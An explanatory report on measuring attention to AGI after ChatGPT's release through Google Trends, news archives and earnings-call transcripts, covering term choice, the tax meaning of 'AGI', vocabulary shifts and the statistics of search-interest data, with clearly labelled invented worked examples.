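# Measuring the spread of AGI talk in news, search and corporate earnings calls after ChatGPT

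## What is being measured, and why attention is not belief

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. For years the term was used mainly by a small group of computer scientists. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, AGI became a topic in newspapers, web searches and large companies' public statements, and researchers and journalists began to count how often it came up.

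An attention measure is any count of how much people search for, write about or mention a subject. Readers often want it to show whether people now expect AGI sooner than they used to, but that is a question about arrival beliefs. An arrival belief is the date that a person or group gives for AGI, or the probabilities they assign to several dates, such as a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060. Attention data are cheaper and more frequent than surveys, so people are tempted to infer beliefs from them. Mellon (2014), in *Internet search data and issue salience*, observed that these advantages had led the media and some researchers to treat search data as a stand-in for public opinion, without systematic evidence that the people searching resemble the public.

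### ChatGPT, AGI and superintelligence

ChatGPT is a program that answers typed questions in conversation. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) said the model could handle follow-up questions, admit mistakes and refuse inappropriate requests. The company had built it from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, using example conversations and rankings from human trainers, and offered it free as a "research preview" to collect feedback. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible-sounding but wrong answers. The announcement does not mention AGI, but O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence*, that building AGI is OpenAI's driving mission.

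Most AI that people encountered before ChatGPT did one kind of job, such as recognising faces or responding to voice commands. ChatGPT is generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. AGI is a level of ability that a system of any type might reach. O'Brien cautioned readers against confusing "generative AI" with the similar-sounding "artificial general intelligence".

AGI has no agreed definition. "I don't think there is agreement on what the term means," the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton told O'Brien. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while OpenAI's definition refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 review that covered nine definitions and case studies dating back to the 1950s.

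Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every cognitive task, though the wording varies here too. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announced a campaign for the Future of Life Institute to prohibit its development. The campaign uses a lower threshold, AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". An article can discuss superintelligence at length without using the letters AGI, so a count of that term alone would miss it.

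### Searches, articles and earnings calls

People search for their own reasons and with no interviewer present, which is much of the appeal of search data. The usual source is Google Trends, a public tool that charts the popularity of search terms over time. Google takes a sample of searches, divides those on a topic by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the result from 0 to 100. The chart therefore shows relative popularity, not the number of searches. Journalists are among the intended users. In a lesson from the Google News Initiative, the company's training programme for newsrooms, a reporter checks whether searches about the Zika virus have recently risen.

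Journalists and editors produce the news, so a count of articles mainly records what they thought worth publishing. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2018) argue in *The importance of salience*, a study of climate policy in the American states, that newspaper counts reflect the concerns of media and political elites better than those of the public, since editors favour novelty and conflict. Two large archives make such counts possible. Media Cloud holds over a billion stories from more than 25,000 sources. According to its *About us* page, the project began at Harvard in 2011 to study the influence of citizen bloggers on digital news, and two universities and a research group now run it. GDELT, created by the web researcher Kalev Leetaru, covers broadcast, print and online news in more than 100 languages. The GDELT Project's *The GDELT Story* describes the aim of building "a catalog of human societal-scale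 behavior and beliefs", but the archive contains mostly news, so it includes beliefs only when somebody reports them.

An earnings call is a conference call in which a company's top managers, usually the chief executive and chief financial officer, present its latest results to financial analysts and investors. Companies whose shares trade on American exchanges generally hold one every quarter. *Earnings*, a Baruch College library guide for finance students, explains that the company usually publishes its results first, then the managers explain them and give their view of the industry, and then analysts ask questions. American companies have had a legal reason to let everyone listen since August 2000, when regulators adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, which requires a company to release important information to all investors at the same time.

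Commercial services publish transcripts of these calls, and anyone with access can search them for a word. FactSet, a financial data company, does this for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"* (Butters, 2026) reports the results for the first quarter of 2026. Managers on these calls choose their words for an audience that may buy or sell the company's shares. The transcripts also include analysts' questions, so a company can be counted because an analyst raised the subject and the chief executive dismissed it.

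### Four things a rising count can reflect

Suppose a schoolteacher who had vaguely assumed that machines would think as well as people within her lifetime hears the term AGI on the radio and searches for it on Google. She reads two articles and concludes that it is a century away. Her search raises the total even though she now expects AGI later, and it counts the same as a search by a neighbour who reads the same articles and concludes that AGI is five years away. An engineer who has followed the field since university moves her own forecast from 2045 to 2032 without searching for anything, so her change of mind does not affect the total.

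Ines's search reflected awareness, since she had come across a new word and wanted to know what it meant. A rising count can also reflect interest in a product, concern about a risk, or a changed belief about AGI's arrival. A person may have one of these without the others, or several at once, and the evidence linking them to attention varies in quality.

There is some direct evidence that searches track awareness. *Assessing Criterion Validity of Using Internet Searches* built an index of Google searches about three United States Supreme Court cases and compared it with a telephone survey of public knowledge of the decisions. The index predicted awareness in two of the three statistical models. That is a fair result for a free data source, but the index's failure in the third model is a reason not to assume that every rise in searches means a better-informed public.

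Interest in products is probably the largest source of confusion after 2022, because a product launch set off the talk. Someone who wants help with a letter searches for "AI chatbot", and an analyst asks when a company's new AI assistant will earn money. Neither has AGI in mind, but both add to a count of "AI". Counting "AGI" instead reduces this problem, but that term has commercial uses too. Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes AGI as a rallying cry that shapes marketing materials as well as research plans, and O'Brien notes that announcing an ambition to build it may help a company recruit researchers. An executive can therefore have good reasons to mention AGI regardless of when he or she expects it to arrive.

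The political scientists Bromley-Trujillo and Poe split the public importance of an issue into attention and problem status, the degree to which people see something as a problem. They measured attention with state-level Google searches on environmental problems, and problem status with opinion polls on how serious climate change is. They separated the two because people may follow a subject closely out of curiosity without worrying about it, or may tell a pollster they are worried about something they have never read about.

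Attention and belief do sometimes move together. Mellon compared weekly Google searches in the United States with answers to Gallup's long-running poll question asking people to name the country's most important problem. Searches tracked the answers for fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism, but less closely for other subjects. All four were familiar political issues on which Gallup already had years of answers. AGI is a technical term that many people are meeting for the first time, and a surge of searches for it could easily come from people like Ines. The result for fuel prices therefore gives little reason to expect the same of AGI without a separate test.

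Attention data are an even weaker measure of when, or whether, people expect AGI to arrive. A search for "AGI" doesn't show when the searcher expects it, and an article arguing that AGI will never come counts the same as one predicting it for next year. Google warns that Trends is not a scientific poll, and that a spike shows only that many users seem to be searching for a topic "for some unspecified reason". The political scientist Bernard Cohen similarly wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about" (quoted in *Agenda Setting Theory*, a Montgomery College textbook chapter).

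*Capturing Curiosity* compared Google searches and *New York Times* coverage on health care, global warming and terrorism, and found that the two measures broadly agreed. This is good evidence that both pick up attention. If searches and articles about AGI rise together, an analyst can be more confident that attention rose, but learns nothing more about what anyone expects.

Attention and belief may still be connected. Someone who comes to believe that AGI is ten years off has a reason to read about it, and someone who reads about it may change their mind. But the change could go in either direction, and the count doesn't measure which.

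### The counting terms, on ten invented articles

People who count words in documents often use a few terms from the study of document search. The small archive of ten invented articles below illustrates these terms. In the example, an analyst searches the archive for "AGI" to find writing about artificial general intelligence.

| Article | Times "AGI" appears | About artificial general intelligence? |
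|---|---|---|
| 1. Interview with the head of an AI company | 6 | Yes |
| 2. Report on a new AI model | 2 | Yes |
| 3. Opinion column on AI and jobs | 1 | Yes |
| 4. Advice on tax returns ("adjusted gross income") | 3 | No |
| 5. Feature on "human-level AI" | 0 | Yes |
| 6. Review of a book on "machines that think like us" | 0 | Yes |
| 7–10. Football, weather, an election, a recipe | 0 | No |

Document frequency is the number or share of documents that contain the term at least once. Here it is four articles, or 40%. Term frequency is how often the term occurs, in total or per document. Here it is 12 in total, or 1.2 per article. If the interview in article 1 had contained the term twenty times, the total would have risen from 12 to 26, but the document frequency would still have been four. Butters reports a document frequency for "AI", so a call on which the chief executive says it fifty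 times counts the same as a call with a single passing mention.

The denominator is the total that a raw count is divided by, in this case ten articles. (For Butters it is 498 calls, of which 337 contained "AI".) Suppose that a month later the archive has grown to twenty articles and six of them contain "AGI". The raw count has risen by half, from four to six, but the share has fallen from 40% to 30%. The GDELT Project, a real archive, states that its list of sources grows daily, so its raw count of articles containing almost any common word will tend to rise even if journalists write just as they did before. A change like this, caused by how the data are put together rather than by anything people did, is called an artefact.

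Precision is the share of hits that are about the subject. Three of the four hits qualify and the tax column does not, so precision is 75%. Recall is the share of relevant items that the query finds. Five articles deal with artificial general intelligence and the query found three, so recall is 60%. An analyst can estimate precision by reading a sample of the hits. Estimating recall takes more work, because the analyst has to find the missed articles some other way. Neither check is possible in this form with Google Trends, which releases only combined figures, so outsiders cannot read the individual searches.

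Measurement error distorts a trend mainly when the error changes over time. Suppose the same ten subjects come up again the following year, but articles 5 and 6 now use the fashionable abbreviation "AGI". The query returns six hits instead of four, although the number of articles about the subject is still five. A chart would show this as a 50% rise in attention, when only the vocabulary of two articles had changed. Because "AGI" went from a specialist term to a common one during exactly the years in question, part of any measured rise probably comes from such changes in wording.

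### The order of work

The first step in measuring AGI talk is to choose which words to count, because that choice limits the precision and recall of every later result. The next is to collect counts from searches, news archives and company transcripts, each with a suitable denominator. Dating the rise and estimating how much of it ChatGPT accounts for should wait until the series is well built, since a jump in a badly built one may come only from the data. The last step is to compare the series with beliefs about when AGI will arrive, as people have stated them in surveys and forecasts. That comparison needs answers from roughly the same people whose attention the series records, over the same period, and to much the same question each time.

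## Choosing which words to count

Two analysts can search the same newspapers and reach different conclusions about AGI, because one counted "AI" and the other counted "artificial general intelligence". A broad term finds most of the relevant articles along with a great many irrelevant ones. A narrow term returns mostly relevant articles but misses many others. These eight terms are the likeliest candidates:

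| Term | What a count of it picks up | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | Almost everything on the subject, from chatbots and chips to face recognition | Only a small and unknown share is about AGI |
| "artificial intelligence" | Formal writing, and articles that spell the term out once | Misses people who say only "AI". As an exact phrase it also misses "artificial general intelligence", which has a word in between |
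| "generative AI" | Programs that produce text, images or sound | Misses the short form "GenAI" and most discussion of AGI |
| "ChatGPT" | Interest in one product | Misses rival products, and has no history before November 2022 |
| "AGI" | Discussion among people who know the abbreviation | Has several unrelated meanings |
| "artificial general intelligence" | Discussion that spells the term out, with few false hits | Misses people who use only the abbreviation |
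| "superintelligence" | Discussion of AI that far exceeds people | Misses AI that only matches people, and since September 2026 picks up ordinary software |
| "human-level AI" | The idea of AGI in plainer words, including in older texts | Rare, and can also describe a program that matches people at a single game |

Plain "AI" is the worst choice for measuring AGI talk, although it gives the biggest numbers. Kaiser, in *"AI" discourse as misinformation*, used Media Cloud to chart American news coverage by month from November 2020 to November 2023, and found that journalists usually wrote just "AI" without specifying the kind. Kaiser argues that this misleads readers, who know AI from films and may picture AGI while reading about a chatbot, though the chart can't show what readers picture. It does show that a count of "AI" mixes the two subjects, which can't be separated using the total alone.

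### "AGI" on American tax returns

In the United States, AGI also stands for adjusted gross income, a line on the income tax return that shows a person's taxable income from all sources minus certain items such as student loan interest. It affects who can claim various tax credits, and people who file electronically often have to enter the previous year's figure to prove their identity. Good Morning America published a list of top tax questions on Google that includes "What is adjusted gross income?"

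Such searches cluster in a few months of the year. Hoopes, Reck and Slemrod (2014), in *Taxpayer Search for Information*, studied when Americans looked up capital gains tax, the tax on profits from selling assets such as shares. They combined Google searches from 2004 to 2013 with views of a Wikipedia page and calls to the tax authority's telephone line. Interest rose during the tax season (mid-January to mid-April), spiked just before the filing deadline and then fell sharply. All three sources showed this pattern, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of how Google scales its data. Google's *The taxman searcheth* (2011) described similar peaks for tax searches generally, in January to early February and again in early April. The pattern was still present in 2025, when tax searches reached a record and peaked in the week of 15 April, according to MediaPost.

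None of these sources charted "AGI" itself. But searches for "AGI" in its tax sense, adjusted gross income, probably follow the filing season at least as closely as searches about capital gains tax do. Adjusted gross income matters to almost everyone who files a return, while capital gains tax matters only to people who have sold something.

This seasonality complicates studies of ChatGPT's effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT about six weeks before a tax season began. American searches for "AGI" would very likely have risen from November 2022 to April 2023 even if nobody had heard of artificial general intelligence.

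Tax is the most common unrelated meaning of AGI, but there are others. Alamos Gold, a Canadian mining company, trades under the stock symbol AGI, so the letters appear in market reports. AGI is also the name of an Italian news agency, and the French word *agi* means "acted". Searches in many archives ignore capitalization, so a worldwide count can include all of these.

### Ways to separate the meanings

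Searching for the full phrase "artificial general intelligence" removes nearly all the results about tax, but it also misses relevant uses, because people who already know the term tend to abbreviate it. The share it misses changes over time. Journalists spell out a new term for their readers, and many stop once it is familiar, so the full phrase can become rarer while the subject becomes more common. Google Trends also provides no data when too few people search for a phrase, a problem Hoopes and his co-authors ran into when they wanted more specific terms.

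Another remedy is to filter by companion words. For example, the analyst can count an article only if it contains "AGI" and also "OpenAI", "DeepMind" or "artificial", or reject any article that contains "IRS", the initials of the American tax authority. This works well for news archives and company transcripts, which have plenty of surrounding text, but badly for searches, which are often only a word or two long. Google Trends can, however, group searches into topics by meaning. The companion words need checking too, because journalists mentioned OpenAI far more often after ChatGPT than before. A query that requires its name will therefore find a larger share of the relevant articles in 2024 than in 2019, which would exaggerate the rise in coverage.

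An analyst can also leave out January to April. Dropping all of April is safer than stopping at the 15th, because the filing deadline can fall as late as the 18th. Some tax interest remains in other months. In May 2008, traffic to the tax authority's website stayed high because people wanted to know about rebates in a new economic stimulus law. Hoopes, Reck and Slemrod also found that searches about capital losses rose sharply that October, when the stock market crashed, and rose further in December. Leaving out January to April also removes real AGI news, such as the publication in March 2023 of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a much-discussed paper by Microsoft researchers on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Comparing each April with the previous April avoids leaving out months, but it assumes that tax interest stays about the same from year to year, which the 2025 record gives reason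 to doubt.

Searches in other countries can help show whether tax season raises American searches for "AGI". British taxpayers deal with "adjusted net income", so the American tax calendar should have little effect on British searches for the term. If American searches rise every March and April and British searches don't, tax is the likely reason. British data can't replace American data, however, because it measures the attention of different people.

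### Correcting a count by hand

Where the analyst can read the documents, a more direct solution is to read a random sample of the hits and estimate how many are relevant. In an invented example, an analyst searches an archive of American news for "AGI" and gets 1,000 articles from April and 1,000 from October. The archive is the same size in both months. She reads 100 randomly chosen articles from each month.

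| | April | October |
|---|---|---|
| Articles containing "AGI" | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Articles read | 100 | 100 |
| About artificial general intelligence | 40 | 90 |
| Estimated precision | 40% | 90% |
| Margin of error (95%) | ±9.6 points | ±5.9 points |
| Corrected count | 400 | 900 |
| Likely range | 304–496 | 841–959 |

The corrected count is the number of hits multiplied by the estimated precision. For the margin of error, the usual formula is

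1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the estimated precision, as a fraction, and n is the number of articles read. For April this gives 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 0.096. If the analyst drew many such samples, about 95% of the ranges she calculated this way would contain the true figure.

The raw count was flat, but coverage of artificial general intelligence more than doubled. The estimated increase is 500 articles, with a margin of about 113 either way (the square root of 96² + 59²), so sampling error can't explain it. If she had checked only the October articles and applied their 90% precision to both months, she would have estimated 900 articles for each month and missed the increase. Precision needs to be estimated separately for each period, or at least once for the tax season and once for the rest of the year.

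A sample of 100 is enough for a difference this large but not for a small one. Halving the margin of error requires reading four times as many articles. The articles must also be drawn at random, because the first 100 results in an archive are often the newest or the ones its software ranks as most relevant. The formula is unreliable when precision is close to 0% or 100%, so statisticians then use other methods, such as the Wilson interval.

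A hand-checked sample corrects for precision but not for recall. If a separate check showed that searching for "AGI" finds only 60% of the relevant articles in October, the analyst's best estimate of the total would be 900 divided by 0.6, or 1,500. The recall correction is usually much less reliable than the precision correction, and it matters more as the vocabulary changes.

### Companies drop "AGI", and Huang declares it achieved

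The abbreviation AGI is recent, so a historical count would also need older names such as "real AI" and "strong AI". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, traces "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, which soon fell into obscurity. The computer scientist Shane Legg came up with the phrase independently in the early 2000s and suggested the abbreviation. His colleague Ben Goertzel had considered the two older names.

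In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term" (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also disliked the term and spoke of "powerful AI". In December, The Verge's *It’s the great AGI rebrand* (2025) described technology executives as abandoning "AGI" for any other term they could find. Feedbagel's summary of that article, *AI Companies Shift Away from "AGI" Terminology in Marketing and Communications*, names OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

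The reasons for the drop in "AGI" matter for anyone who wants to infer beliefs from the count, because different reasons can produce the same count. Goldman links the change partly to GPT-5, an OpenAI model that disappointed many people in August 2025, and to a growing sense that progress might be slower than promised. If so, some of the drop would reflect people expecting AGI to arrive later. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that Altman was avoiding the word to escape regulation while still building more powerful models. A drop for that reason would not be evidence of anyone's expectations.

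Contracts gave companies another reason to be careful. Kahn cites a report that Microsoft's 2023 agreement with OpenAI defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract" would come soon. An article quoting that remark contains "AGI", but in a sense most readers wouldn't guess.

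On 6 November 2025, Microsoft announced a team to work on "humanist superintelligence". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman (2025), described AGI as matching people at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond them. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), published the same day, treated both terms as broad names for systems that equal or surpass humans. Someone who switches from one term to the other may therefore still be discussing the same subject.

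"AGI" returned to the headlines a few months later with a different claim, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had asked whether an AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang added that the company needn't keep that value, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Kahn notes that few AI researchers accept Fridman's test, which is much narrower than matching people across most cognitive tasks.

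On 6 September, Huang declared for the second time that AGI had arrived, in a post on X after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model trained on Nvidia's chips. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*, called it his most provocative statement of the AI boom. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already announced an "AGI era". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that on Nvidia's earnings call of 26 August, Huang had dismissed AGI as a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. A count of AGI mentions in earnings calls would include the dismissal but miss both declarations, because he made those elsewhere.

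These statements also change what a mention of "AGI" is likely to be about. In 2023 an article using the term was usually about something that might happen, but by September 2026 it might be about whether a product already on sale qualifies as AGI. A chart that plots mentions from both years as one line therefore combines two different subjects.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

"Superintelligence" then changed more abruptly. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers machine-based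 systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, which arguably includes spam filters. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, so the official meaning may change again.

Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". In *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026), some companies said they would use "SI" with the federal government, while others doubted that the term would spread much further. Huang went further than most and called data centres "superintelligence factories". The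 public has shown little enthusiasm so far. In a YouGov poll that Lawler cites, 53% thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two words, so spelling can roughly separate the older meaning from the official one. But news reports on the order often use the single word. "SI" is a worse search term than "AGI" because it also stands for the international system of units and *Sports Illustrated*.

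### What a fixed word list does to the trend

Changes in vocabulary can look like changes in attention. Suppose newspapers publish 300 articles a month about AI that matches or exceeds people, and that this number never changes. In the first year, 240 of them contain "AGI". In the second, some writers switch to "superintelligence" and only 150 articles a month still use "AGI", so a count of that term alone falls by more than a third. Adding "superintelligence" to the search recovers all 300. In the third year, newspapers also publish 200 articles a month about ordinary government software that is now called "super intelligence". The wider search returns 500, even though coverage of AI that matches or exceeds people has not grown.

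An analyst can limit the error from changing vocabulary by keeping two series. One uses the original words throughout. The other applies an updated list to the whole period and counts each article once, however many of the words it contains. When the two series diverge, the vocabulary has probably changed, and hand-checking a sample of articles from before and after the split can show how. For "superintelligence", one such sample should be split at 29 September 2026, and the person checking it should record whether each article means AI beyond human ability or just AI.

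## Reading Google Trends

Google Trends charts almost any search term back to 2004 for free, so it is usually the first tool people try to see how interest in AGI has changed. Its charts are easy to misread because they show relative search interest, which is a term's share of searches scaled to its highest point in the chart.

### How Google makes the figure

Google begins with a random sample, because processing all of the billions of searches it handles each day would take too long. According to Google's help page, it removes repeated searches by the same person within a short time, as well as searches that contain apostrophes or other special characters. A search for "what's AGI" may therefore drop out while "whats AGI" stays in. For each day, week or month on the chart, Google divides the sampled searches for the term by all the sampled searches from the same place. It then sets the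 highest of these shares to 100, scales the others in proportion and rounds them to whole numbers:

figure = 100 × (k / n) ÷ (the highest k / n in the chart)

Here k is the number of sampled searches for the term in a given week, and n is the total number of sampled searches that week.

In this invented example, searches for a term rise every week. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses all searches instead of a sample.

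| Week | Searches for the term | All searches | Share | Trends figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 100 million | 0.030% | 60 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 100 million | 0.050% | 100 |
| 3 | 54,000 | 120 million | 0.045% | 90 |
| 4 | 60,000 | 150 million | 0.040% | 80 |

Between weeks 2 and 4, searches for the term rose by 20%, but its Google Trends figure fell by 20% because searches for everything else grew faster. Total searches, the denominator, can grow suddenly. *Google Says Search Hit All-Time Usage High During World Cup* (Southern, 2026) reports a Google executive's announcement in July 2026 that Search use had set a record during Argentina's comeback win over Egypt. If as many people looked up AGI during the match as on an ordinary evening, an hourly chart would still have shown a dip.

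The scaling also means that a week's figure can change when later weeks are added to the chart. If a big announcement in week 5 raises the term's share to 0.2%, week 5 becomes the new 100, and week 2, which used to be 100, becomes 25. Two articles can print different figures for the same week and both be right, so a Trends figure means little unless the writer also gives the place, the period and the other terms in the chart.

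A single chart can show up to five terms or places on one scale. Each chart sets its own highest point to 100, so an analyst can't compare a 70 from a British chart with a 70 from an American one. Even within one chart, equal figures for two regions mean equal shares of each region's searches, and a small region reaches the same share with far fewer people.

### Search terms and topics

One of the two ways to enter a subject in Google Trends is as a "search term", which covers every search that contains its words, in any order and with other words around them (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025, *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*). The term "AGI" therefore includes searches like "where is AGI on my tax return". Quotation marks restrict the term to an exact phrase, and a plus sign combines alternatives, such as "superintelligence" and "super intelligence".

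A "topic" is a group of searches that Google judges to be about the same thing. It includes misspellings, acronyms and all languages, according to Google's explanation, quoted in Search Engine Journal. Google gives the example of its parent company, Alphabet Inc. Typing "alphabet" also counts searches for many other meanings of the word, and choosing the company's topic avoids them. In *15 tips for getting the most out of Google Trends*, Rogers (2021), then the tool's data editor, recommends using a topic wherever one is available.

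The topic is the better choice for AGI, since it should leave out most tax searches and include people who search in Spanish or Japanese. But outsiders can't see which searches Google has put into a topic, and abbreviations seem prone to misclassification. The OECD built its charts of AI searches from Google's topics, and its methodological note, *Google Trends Data*, describes removing the drawing program Adobe Illustrator from the subjects that Google had linked to "AI". An analyst can test the AGI topic for the same fault by charting it for the United States over several years and looking for a rise during tax season.

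### Zeros and noise

A zero in a Google Trends chart means that the term had too few searches for Google to report a figure. Google keeps the threshold secret, and many queries fall below it. *Estimating the Total Volume of Queries to a Search Engine* (2021) got a volume from Trends for only about 18,500 of 120,000 sampled queries, or 15%.

Zeros are a particular problem for AGI because the full phrase was rare before 2022. If a series goes from mostly zeros to small positive figures, the increase looks enormous, but part of it may only reflect the term crossing Google's threshold. The number of zeros can also change without any change in searches. At the start of 2024, Djorno and colleagues saw zeros increase by 40% across their set of flu-related searches. For "nasal congestion" in Alaska, the proportion of zeros roughly doubled between their February and April downloads. They suspect Google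 had updated its algorithm.

Figures above zero contain random error because each chart comes from a sample. For a rare term, this error is typically about 1/√k of the figure, where k is again the number of sampled searches for the term. With 25 such searches in a week, the figure is typically off by about 20%, and with 2,500, by about 2%. Google doesn't release k, so an analyst has to estimate the error by downloading the same chart more than once.

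Google Trends bases its figures on a sample of searches. Google stores each result for the rest of the day and draws a new sample only after midnight UTC, so a second download on the same UTC day returns the same figures. Samples from different days can differ widely. *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) compared repeated downloads of economic topics in the United States and Brazil and found correlations between samples as low as 0.496, where 1 would mean the two series moved together perfectly. The less often people searched for a topic, the more its samples differed. Many published studies using Trends don't mention the problem.

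The usual remedy is to average several downloads. Averaging 25 independent samples cuts the sampling error to a fifth, since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends* (2020), a study of responses to web surveys, used 974 charts for each term. Each chart covered 244 days and started one day later than the last, so every day of 2016 and 2017 appeared in 244 charts. The study rescaled each chart to match the previous one on the days they shared, then averaged the figures for each day. Few people need that much precision. For a chart of "artificial general intelligence" in one country, ten downloads on ten different days would be a reasonable start, though this is too slow for anyone who needs a day's figure on the same day.

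Google also adds random noise to protect privacy. By July 2026, its help page warned that charts of little-searched terms sometimes show this noise instead of real interest, and that readers shouldn't take isolated spikes as evidence of searches. The March 2026 version of the page had no such warning. Google says the noise is always present but doesn't say when it began adding it, so a small spike in an older chart of "superintelligence" might also be noise.

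### Linking charts through a common term

Rounding can reduce a term's figures to zero when another term in the same chart is far more popular. In *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, West (2020) charted worldwide searches for five Bavarian towns during 2019. Munich was so much more popular than the small town of Arnstorf that Arnstorf's figure was zero every week. The same could happen to "superintelligence" in a chart with "ChatGPT".

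West's solution, Google Trends Anchor Bank or G-TAB, links the two terms through others of intermediate popularity. If a first chart shows that term y peaks at a fifth of term x, and a second shows that term z peaks at a quarter of y, then z peaks at a twentieth of x. In West's notation, where r is the ratio of two terms' peaks:

r(z, x) = r(z, y) × r(y, x)

The figures in this longer chain are invented. Google rounds to whole numbers, so a reported 20 could be anything from 19.5 to 20.5. The last column shows how this rounding affects the ratio.

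| Chart | More popular term | Less popular term | Ratio | Range due to rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "facebook", 100 | "pizza", 20 | 0.20 | 0.195–0.205 |
| 2 | "pizza", 100 | "falafel", 25 | 0.25 | 0.245–0.255 |
| 3 | "falafel", 100 | "superintelligence", 20 | 0.20 | 0.195–0.205 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives 0.01, so "superintelligence" peaks at 1% of "facebook". Multiplying the lowest possible values of the ratios, then the highest, puts the true figure between about 0.93% and 1.07%. A single chart of both terms would show a peak of 1 for "superintelligence", which could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%.

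G-TAB automates this. It builds a bank of anchor terms, mostly foods in West's demonstration, sorts them by popularity and calculates each one's popularity relative to a reference term, "facebook". When a user enters a new term, the program compares it with an anchor from the middle of the bank, then continues in the more popular or less popular half, depending on the result, until it finds an anchor of similar popularity. For 200 Bavarian towns, it made about two requests to Google per town. Munich was about 2% as popular as "facebook", and Arnstorf about 0.003%.

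Every extra link in the chain of anchors adds some rounding error, but a link between two terms of very unequal popularity adds a lot. West calculates that the best spacing is for each anchor to be about 37% as popular as the next one up. The method's error range covers rounding but not the sampling error in each chart, so for rare terms an analyst should build the chain several times on different days.

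On 24 July 2025, Google announced an early test version of a Trends API, which lets a program request the data directly (Google, 2025). The website rescales every chart to its own peak, but the API uses one scale for all requests, so users can join results from different months and compare dozens of terms. The figures still don't give the number of searches. Google opened the API to a limited number of developers at first, and applicants had to join a queue.

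The API covers only the past 1,800 days. In early December 2026, that reaches back to about the end of 2021, which leaves eleven months of data, and a single tax season, from before ChatGPT's release. The window moves forward every day, so if Google keeps the limit, the last of this earlier data will disappear from the API in early November 2027. Researchers with access would need to save it before then.

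### AI Impacts' comparison in February 2023

*How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, was one of the earliest attempts to measure ChatGPT's effect on searches. Google Trends doesn't give absolute search numbers, so Stewart charted AI subjects next to familiar ones to give a sense of scale.

| Subject | Where | Change | Compared with |
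|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Up about 15 times since ChatGPT's announcement | Previously below Blockbuster Video, a defunct rental chain; then about level with Samsung |
| AI | Worldwide | Roughly tripled in under a year | From about the level of dinosaurs to that of birds |
| AI alignment | Worldwide | Roughly quadrupled in two years | About as obscure as colonizing the Moon |

Since ChatGPT's release, Americans had also searched for it more often than for Taylor Swift, but only about a third as often as for the word game Wordle.

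The increase for OpenAI is very hard to explain without ChatGPT. The tripling for AI is harder to attribute to ChatGPT, because Stewart measured it from the test release of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, several months earlier. For AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, Stewart couldn't tell from the chart whether either product had made a difference. He was judging by eye and said he had done no statistical analysis.

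Searches for alignment didn't visibly jump with searches for OpenAI in the first three months, which suggests that attention to a product doesn't automatically spread to the larger questions about AI. Stewart didn't chart AGI, so this is only indirect evidence that interest in AGI also lagged, but it is a good reason not to use searches for "ChatGPT" or "AI" as a substitute for searches for "AGI".

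Search interest in the comparison subjects can change too. Stewart noted that Wordle had fallen to about a third of its spring 2022 volume, so ChatGPT would have looked much smaller beside the Wordle of a year earlier. Canback (2026) used the same approach in March 2026 in *Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States*, comparing AI with Taylor Swift, Donald Trump, YouTube and several sports, and concluded that AI had "clearly captured the nation's attention". That analysis, published on a personal website, covers AI in general and doesn't separate out AGI.

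### Searches for AGI and superintelligence up to late 2026

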